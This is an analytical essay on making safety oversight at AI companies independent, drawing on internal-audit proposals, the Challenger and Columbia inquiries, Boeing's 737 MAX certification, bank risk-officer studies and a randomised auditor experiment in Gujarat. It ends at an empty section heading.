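In their theory, Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. They defend this assumption by arguing that finding information takes effort, so advocates look only for what they would want to show. That fits a lawyer better than an engineer, who comes across bad results during ordinary work. An engineer arguing for release has an incentive to leave out a dangerous ability she discovered by accident, which is one more reason for safety staff to run their own tests.

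The rewards also pose a practical problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that *Advocates* lets the decision maker commit to paying people by outcome, an assumption they drop. To pay this way, an AI company would have to promise its safety staff a bonus for stopping a launch, and pay it just after losing the revenue. In practice, safety staff are more likely to be rewarded with a good reputation among colleagues who share their concerns. If they gain only from stopping a launch, they also have no reason to look for a cheap fix that would let it go ahead safely.

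Rigid rules can make advocates unnecessary. Palumbo, an economist who compares legal systems, argues that when the decision maker has little discretion, she can leave the search to an unbiased investigator who will report truthfully. An AI company can try this by deciding in advance which test results rule out a release, so that the tester has nothing to argue about. But a fixed list of tests is of little use against a danger that nobody thought to include. In Palumbo's analysis, the better arrangement depends on how likely a search is to find anything.

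The hardest assumption to meet is that someone neutral makes the decision. A chief executive who hears both sides may have promised investors a launch, and if he favors release for that reason, better evidence from the safety staff may not change his decision. The board is a more plausible judge, although directors with large shareholdings aren't neutral either. It also needs a way to know whether both sides have shown it everything.

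### Internal auditors at AI companies

Large companies in other industries use internal auditors for this purpose. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer manages risks and tells the board how large they are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that account. At an AI company, safety staff rather than the auditor could therefore argue against release. The auditor would check whether the builders had left out a test or withheld results from the safety staff.

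Schuett thinks internal auditors should examine how a company chooses which dangers to test for, since it may have missed some. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that seem too optimistic. They could hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security. They could also interview staff, attend meetings and read documents to find out whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework or complies only superficially.

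Schuett also wants internal audit to be a point of contact for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The auditors could take the matter to the board without going through the research lead. Sensitive details would also stay inside the company, which matters if publishing them could cause harm. He admits that this isn't a typical task for internal auditors.

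How much a company would have to change depends on its size. In his earlier paper on the three lines model, Schuett wrote that most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. He advised those companies to assign some of them to AI. Medium-sized labs usually had no internal auditors, so he advised them to create a team or give the job to at least one person. In the 2023 paper, which he later updated, he found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function, though he said some might have one under another name.

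The earlier paper also explains how everyone can miss a risk when many people work on safety. Two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with it, or the person responsible may lack the time or knowledge. For catastrophic risks, Schuett would rather have two teams do the same work than leave a gap. He also advises against dividing final responsibility among several executives, which complicates the case for simply adding safety staff.

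### What the auditors would examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) explains that auditors can examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and its findings go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get round a model's safeguards. It also doesn't help prevent theft of the model.

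The surrounding systems include access controls, monitoring and incident response procedures. These change more slowly, and auditors can check them with established computer security methods. For example, an audit might find that a company's routine deletion rule has erased the conversations investigators need to explain an incident, a problem that testing the model would not reveal. These audits can show whether the company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

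Auditing decisions is the cheapest option, since it consists mostly of interviews and reading. An auditor would ask, for example, whether the company has ever released a model despite unresolved safety concerns. It is also the audit that a well-organised but unsafe company could most easily pass. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach but still failed to patch known weaknesses that attackers then used.

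Deciding how often to audit is difficult. Other industries usually audit high-risk areas every year, but Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about two of every three releases. Threats can change just as quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation.

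Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for parts of the company that change slowly, and more frequent ones after serious incidents or unexpected gains in a model's abilities. They also recommend rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give weaker guarantees. Software could check some controls continuously, but someone would have to verify that the software works. These are sensible suggestions, but even a rapid review takes about half the time between releases, so a board that wants audited evidence before each launch will sometimes have to wait for it.

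### Friction, leaks, capture and skill

Proponents of internal audit admit that it has costs. Schuett expects some executives and researchers to find auditors annoying, and to resist them if they fear for their reputations. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Correcting those flaws could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

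Schuett argues that a delay like that can be in the company's own interest. He notes that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell by 9%, or $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But ordinary product testing could catch embarrassing errors in a demo, so the example is weak evidence that a company gains from delaying a popular model over a danger that may never materialise. Where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, auditing may well cost the company more than it saves.

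Auditors could also become a source of leaks. Professional standards call for them to have unrestricted access, but someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues would let generalist auditors read policies and minutes on ordinary company systems. Only technical specialists would see the weights and the results of dangerous tests. They would work in a "clean room", a closed computing environment without internet access from which nobody can copy files, and the company would log everything they did. This is a reasonable precaution, but the logs would also show the company what its auditors are looking at.

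If the company refuses access to technical information, the auditors can't say anything reliable about the model itself. Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state openly that they can offer only "limited assurance" in such cases. This is good advice, because a board may otherwise think the auditors examined the model when they only examined the paperwork.

Capture is harder to prevent. Internal auditors formally report to the board, but Schuett says that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. He also applies to AI a 2008 list by Merhout and Havelka of what makes audits of computer systems succeed. The list includes support from senior management, so managers could weaken an audit by withholding that support. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors as well, and eventually regulation, so that developers don't "grade their own homework".

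Bringing in outsiders solves some of these problems but worsens others. A firm that supplies all of a company's internal auditors looks more independent, but it may want to sell the same company consulting services. It also knows less about how the work is done, and the company has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee lead the audits and hire outside specialists when necessary. The most sensitive material can then stay with the company's own auditors, but the specialists may have to rely on what those auditors tell them.

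All these arrangements need qualified people, and Schuett sees few candidates who know both AI and auditing. He suggests teaching auditors about AI and teaching AI governance experts to audit. An auditor with little technical knowledge could confirm that a test took place, but might not notice that the engineers had made it too easy. The people best able to notice this are often the company's own engineers and safety researchers. If they become auditors, they may have to judge controls they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period first.

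## NASA and Boeing: engineers who answered to the programme

Both sides of the dispute cite the space shuttle. The official inquiries found that the objections before Challenger's last flight came from engineers at the company that had built the part that failed, and that NASA's safety staff took no part in the argument. In Dean Ball's reading, by contrast, NASA's safety teams warned of the danger and the rest of the agency ignored them.

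### The night before Challenger's launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol's engineers learned on the afternoon before the launch that the air was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past the first seal on that flight. In a teleconference with Marshall that evening, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for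 engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

Marshall's managers resisted. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, disputed the evidence, and George Hardy, a deputy director of engineering, said he was appalled. But Hardy also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto. The company asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

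The two people who most needed to hear about Thiokol's concern over the O-rings were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to tell Aldrich, although his deputy had suggested doing so. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but didn't mention the O-rings. At five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and the two sides had resolved it. Lucas wasn't in the chain that approved launches, and he told nobody further up.

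Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he was sure they wouldn't have launched if they had known. After seven deaths he had a strong motive to say so, but the Rogers Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed managers would have gone ahead. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Aldrich and Moore had formal authority over the launch, while the people who controlled the information had real authority.

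Lund's account of why he changed his mind is useful for anyone designing a release review. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Nobody could have, because the seals had often leaked a little without failing. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the rubber, but when the managers asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't.

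### Safety staff nobody thought to invite

The commission titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and the team that made the main decisions during the countdown did not include one.

Their reporting lines were part of the reason. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices answered to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent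 a tenth. NASA had cut these jobs after declaring the shuttle "operational" in 1982, on the theory that routine flights needed less checking.

The safety staff also did their own work badly. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights showed damage or leakage at the O-rings in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half did. Nobody had put the data together, though Marshall's quality director, Wiley Bunn, admitted that his people had it and that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone does. For years their paperwork listed the joint as having a working backup seal, although it was officially classified as having none.

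A better reporting line might not have fixed this. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where Aldrich had his office, proposed that projects stop reporting most of their problems to the programme's managers. He later said he wanted to streamline the system. The Rogers Commission believed that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident, which is plausible given how simple the missing analysis was. Such an organisation would have needed people with the time and skill to do the analysis, and somebody who would read the result.

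NASA also had an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was more independent than anyone at Marshall but knew much less about the boosters. It was limited to nine members and reviewed everything from tyres to management. The commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the details of the booster joint.

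After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, a designation for safety problems serious enough to justify not launching. As project manager, Mulloy could waive the constraint, a power that should have belonged to someone else. He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

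### The reform of 1986

The commission recommended that NASA create a safety office that was independent of its programmes and had direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. An associate administrator would run the office and report to the head of NASA. NASA created the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it.

The commission had also wanted a safety panel close to the work, which would include astronauts and mission controllers and report to the shuttle programme's manager. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that NASA had made the panel report to the new safety chief instead, because officials thought that would make it more independent. The commission's design was more balanced because it called for a body with power outside the programme and one with practical knowledge inside it.

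The more serious failure was in how safety staff were funded. After the next shuttle disaster, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the new associate administrator never got direct authority over safety staff at the field centres, who still depended on the programmes and centres for their funding. GAO had warned in 1990 that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and had recommended central funding, which NASA didn't introduce. A 1999 review again found the safety organisation insufficiently independent, and a 2002 task force wrote that NASA had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission.

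### Three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) notes that the shuttle's original design rules had forbidden the tank to shed any foam. But foam had come off on many earlier flights, the shuttles had returned, and managers now treated the damage as a maintenance matter. This strike was unusually large. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

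Engineers had spent much of the flight trying to get a picture of the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, about using secret Defense Department equipment that could photograph the shuttle in orbit. Formal procedures for such requests existed, according to a NASA case study (2013), but people had rarely used them. Spaceflight Now, drawing on the board's report, counts three separate requests and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Hale and another manager, Lambert Austin, did contact the military. But according to a later NASA presentation, the requests took different routes and shuttle programme managers stopped them all.

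The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers estimating the damage, were then in Lund's position. They had to show that the wing was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had inverted the burden of proof, because a safe organisation makes people prove that an operation is safe. The programme's leaders had decided long before any analysis began that the strike was only a maintenance problem.

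The analysis was weak too. The team relied on a computer model called Crater, but the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the objects in the tests used to build the model. The Boeing engineers in Houston who ran it had recently taken over the work from a more experienced group in California, and this was their first mission without that group's guidance. Nobody asked the California engineers for help, and the safety staff didn't check the result. The managers running the mission then heard a three-minute version of the team's 40-minute briefing.

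The Houston engineers lacked experience with the model, and a separate safety office wouldn't have supplied it. Ball's side of the argument is strong here, because the knowledge that mattered belonged to people who had done the job for years. But someone whose work didn't depend on the flight schedule might have insisted on calling California and getting the photograph.

### Safety as a service the programme bought

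A NASA programme "bought" safety work from the centre where it was based, and its budget determined how much it could buy. The safety staff therefore depended on the programme they oversaw for their livelihoods. The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one person.

At Johnson, one man represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the safety office at headquarters. Before each launch, he organised a safety review for headquarters in which he was in effect assessing his own work for the programme. The board concluded that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. It found that safety practices were effective among the workers who handled the shuttle, but the failure lay higher up, where somebody had to judge the risk to the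 whole vehicle.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". NASA had created an independent safety office after 1986 but did not give it control over funding or the means to do its own analysis. An AI company could do the same by appointing a head of safety who reports to the board but letting product managers decide how much computing power the testers get.

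### An engineering authority with its own budget

The board looked at the US Navy's submarines for a better model. Naval Reactors, the organisation responsible for nuclear propulsion, had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, certifies that submarines can survive flooding. In both, programme managers look after cost and schedule, while a separate group of engineers owns the technical requirements, and a manager who wants an exception has to ask that group.

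The Columbia Accident Investigation Board stressed that at Naval Reactors the technical authority itself is responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office. Naval Reactors also moves senior staff from headquarters into field jobs to keep them familiar with the work. Its leaders expect people to voice minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, management has to look for the objections itself.

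The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation with its own laboratories that checks rockets for the US Air Force from design to launch. Launches it had verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The military and commercial customers may also have used different rockets and spent different amounts on them, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the checking. The Navy comparison has a similar weakness. The board picked organisations with good records and asked what they had in common, but it did not look for organisations that had the same structure and still had accidents.

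The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board wanted an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's requirements and decide on every waiver. Under that rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. Headquarters would fund the technical authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The headquarters safety office would get its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

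### How NASA changed the design

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer in 2005. Specialists called technical warrant holders each took charge of the requirements in one field. In a statement that SpaceRef published, some outside reviewers of the wider effort wrote that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 immediate recommendations and missed chances to address the dysfunctional behaviour behind both accidents.

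In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced the warrant system with one that runs through the directors of NASA's centres. Engineers and safety specialists with technical authority now work alongside a project, but their authority comes from the chief engineer or the chief of safety, and the project doesn't pay for them. If they and the project manager disagree, each side takes the matter up its own chain of command until someone above both decides. NASA's 2021 project rules keep this structure. It brings the authority closer to the work but also gives power back to the centres, and the Marshall centre's habit of keeping problems to itself was one of the causes of the Challenger accident.

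The new arrangement faced a test in the summer of 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because parts of the tank might still shed foam. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two men accepted his decision without appealing further. The shuttle came home safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The safety chief still had no veto, but the process was considerably better than in 1986, because the objection reached the person responsible unaltered and he had to answer it in public.

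In August 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the space station in Starliner, a Boeing capsule with faulty thrusters. Boeing believed the capsule was safe. NASA's engineers couldn't predict the thrusters' behaviour well enough, and its managers and technical authorities agreed unanimously to bring the capsule back empty. NASA had asked for proof that the capsule was safe, whereas Lund had been asked to prove that a launch was unsafe. Requiring proof of safety sometimes causes delays that may not have been needed. Starliner landed without trouble, so the astronauts might well have survived the trip, but they spent about six more months in orbit.

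### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

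American law lets the FAA delegate such work, and the agency has done so for decades because it has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer. The company paid them, but they dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorises a unit inside the company and the company chooses the unit's members.

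To certify a new aircraft, Boeing generally starts by writing plans that list the rules for each part of the design and explain how it will show that the part complies. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers then run the tests and analyses. For a delegated plan, members of the authorised unit, who are also Boeing employees, check the results and approve them on behalf of the FAA. The FAA supervises the unit and issues the final certificate. For the MAX, the FAA kept many of the plans at first but had delegated most of them by late 2016.

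This process is weak because the FAA can only supervise what it knows about. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

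In November 2016, Boeing surveyed just over 500 of these employees. In the results that the House investigators published, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision. But a regulator can't rely on employees for information if they are afraid to report pressure, whether or not their fear is justified.

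### New reporting lines at Boeing

Before the crashes, most Boeing engineers answered mainly to the managers of the aircraft programme or business they worked for. In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, the company decided that engineers would report through the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Programme managers would still say what they needed and when, but they would no longer control engineers' careers. Boeing also created a central product safety organisation and a safety committee of the board.

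A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's authorised unit and bars the company from interfering with their work. It also called for a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the authorised unit had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still punish unit members through salary decisions or layoff rankings. Many employees didn't trust the confidential channels for reporting problems. Boeing's safety procedures had changed so often that people found them confusing, and senior managers had a better opinion of the safety culture than the staff below them did. The panel also wanted pilots to have more influence on aircraft design, which is a complaint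 that too little practical knowledge went into it.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had removed it for a repair and hadn't put back the four bolts that held it. New reporting lines for design engineers had little bearing on that mistake. In a more relevant case, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million in September 2025. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the authorised unit had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the plane didn't comply with the standards.

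The FAA has nevertheless kept delegating. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit taking alternate weeks. Comparing those weeks could show the agency whether Boeing's unit lets more defects through than FAA inspectors do.

### What the reports support

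The inquiries give good evidence for the builders' claim to know the product best. Thiokol's engineers understood the cold O-rings better than anyone at NASA, and experienced engineers in California might have caught the misuse of Crater. NASA's advisory panel was independent but missed the problem with the booster joint. Safety staff who stay away from the work, or whom the builders leave out, can contribute little to important decisions.

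But the same reports give almost no support for letting a product's managers set its safety standard. Mulloy set aside his own project's launch constraint six times, and the shuttle's managers in 2003 decided that the foam was harmless before they had an analysis. The engineers who knew better answered to people with a schedule to meet. Ball wanted safety to be part of everyone's job, and Thiokol was closer to that than he might expect, since the builders themselves raised the alarm, but they needed a way past their own managers.

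The NASA and Boeing cases strengthen the argument for independence, provided it extends to pay and careers. NASA had an independent safety office at headquarters for 17 years before Columbia, and members of Boeing's unit had the FAA's legal authority. Neither arrangement worked well while a programme paid the staff or a manager could affect their careers. The Navy's solution, which NASA partly adopted, was to give engineers who know the machine the right to refuse a waiver and a salary that doesn't depend on the launch.

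All this evidence comes from organisations where something had already gone wrong. Investigators don't write reports of this length about programmes where engineers answered to managers responsible for the schedule and no accident followed. We can therefore use the reports to understand how this arrangement contributed to particular accidents, but not to estimate how much it raises the risk of one.

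## Banks and factories: the measured effects of independence

Banks are a good place to measure the effects of independence because there are many of them, they publish details of their management, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit them all at about the same time. Their risk managers also have a job much like that of safety staff. Traders can earn bonuses from bets that make a little money in most years and lose a great deal in a bad one, and risk managers are supposed to limit those bets.

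### An index of risk managers' power

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 of the largest US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The researchers read each company's annual filings from 1994 to 2009 and scored the standing of its risk managers. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer is an executive officer, whether the officer is among the company's five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether it includes an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it meets more often than average. Just before the financial crisis, Wells Fargo had the highest score and Corus Bankshares, a much smaller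 company, had the lowest.

The main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the whole sample. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) went with about 11% less tail risk. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. At the average company, that would be a useful but modest reduction, from a fall of 4.7% on a very bad day to one of between 4.4% and 4.1%.

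Having a chief risk officer can't explain much of the difference between the companies in the crisis, because 97% of them had one by 2007. They differed more in how senior the officer was. In 2006, only 30% had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. When Ellul and Yerramilli looked at the officer's pay and the board's oversight separately, lower tail risk in the crisis went mainly with better oversight, and higher profits with better pay. But over the longer period, neither part predicted tail risk by itself once they compared each company only with its own past. The study therefore doesn't show which part of the index a company should copy.

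The index also measures power better than it measures independence, since a well-paid risk officer with a senior title may still owe his job to the chief executive. But a version of the index that added whether the main risk committee of managers reported to the board gave similar results.

### Careful banks may have chosen both

All of these results are correlations, and they could arise even if risk managers achieved nothing. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, which lose 4% on a very bad day, and 50 bold ones, which lose 6%. Cautious banks tend to want a strong risk officer, so 40 of them appoint one, but only 10 of the bold banks do. The banks with strong risk officers then lose 4.4% on average, and the others lose 5.6%. The first group seems about a fifth safer, even though its risk officers had no effect on losses.

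Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this possibility. If companies learned from their mistakes, those that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis should have strengthened their risk management more than the others did, but their scores stayed lower in the following years. This suggests that a company's attitude to risk changes slowly and affects both its trading and its choice of risk managers.

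Comparing each company with its own past solves part of the problem, because a permanently cautious culture can't explain why tail risk fell in the years after the score rose. But a new chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year. To allow for this, the authors predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. The test is sensible, but companies of similar size may also have faced the same pressure from regulators or investors to take less risk. The authors believe that both explanations are partly true and very hard to tell apart.

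Companies with high scores at first seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the study allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest companies. A difference that held up would have made the causal story more convincing. If strong risk managers protected their banks, the study doesn't show that they did it by limiting holdings of these securities.

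Higher scores went with better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in normal years, so share prices gave companies little reason to strengthen risk management before a crisis. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, explain why a good risk officer could look like a bad one during a boom. If the officer persuades the bank to take less risk, its shareholders earn less than those of its rivals, and the officer can't yet point to the losses this has prevented.

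### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi and colleagues' study is more relevant to the dispute about safety staff because it examined whom a bank's chief risk officer reports to. They collected 2006 governance data on 372 US banks and compared the banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than other banks, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the study's other measures of risk management, including a dedicated risk committee and a seat for the risk officer on the executive board, made no clear difference.

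Supporters of an independent safety function would expect this result, but careful banks may again have chosen both the reporting line and the safer business. Researchers who test many features of a bank will also find some that seem to matter only by chance. Aebi and colleagues call their result robust, but it does not fit easily with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which is based mostly on the officer's existence, rank and pay. The samples may explain part of the conflict, since one study covers only very large companies and the other includes many small banks.

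It is also unclear whether a more independent board makes a bank safer. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. They describe similar results by Erkens and colleagues for 296 financial firms in 30 countries, and the opposite result by Cornett and colleagues for about 300 American banks. Beltratti and Stulz found that, among 98 banks in several countries, those with the most shareholder-friendly boards did worse. They suggest that these boards had pushed for risks that investors wanted at the time. A risk officer who reports to such a board may find that it wants the risky trades as much as the chief executive does.

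Share returns are a questionable measure of safety. Erkens and colleagues found that firms with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which cost existing shareholders money but benefited creditors. These boards did badly by share price, even though they had made their firms less likely to fail. The same measure would be misleading for an AI company, where a delayed release could hurt shareholders and protect everyone else.

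A later study, *Risk governance*, looked at US bank holding companies that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. It found that "risk appetite" practices, in which the board itself limits how much risk the company may take, were strongly associated with performance and tail risk. This gives some support to the idea that a board should approve the safety standard as well as hear complaints about it. But the finding is again an association, and companies that adopt a new standard early may differ from those that wait.

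### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Only an experiment can rule out the possibility that careful organisations choose independent overseers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board.

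Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

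The researchers worked with the board and randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of factories in the old system, where the auditors didn't expect it.

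Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would pass but still look plausible.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
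| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, where the factory no longer hired them and somebody might repeat their measurements. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

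About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and Duflo and colleagues think this was because the board usually reserved harsh penalties for them. The board threatened to close the factory or cut off its power or water in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the factory was up to 1.5 times over the limit.

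The result for pollution is less certain than the result for reporting. A few factories in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But the researchers have good reason to think the readings were genuine, because the same factories had polluted heavily before. Each year about three in ten factories filed no audit, and the dirtiest ones may have been the most likely not to file. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and checkers might start to collude if it went on longer.

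The experiment also cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers also argue that each part depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks, and if nobody rechecked the readings, auditors could collect the higher fee without reporting accurately. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

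Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang's study of a credit rating agency, which is a closer parallel to safety staff inside a company. One team at the agency handled new business and another monitored existing ratings. The monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The monitors may have had other advantages, such as more recent information, but the study does at least compare colleagues at the same company.

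### What AI companies could copy

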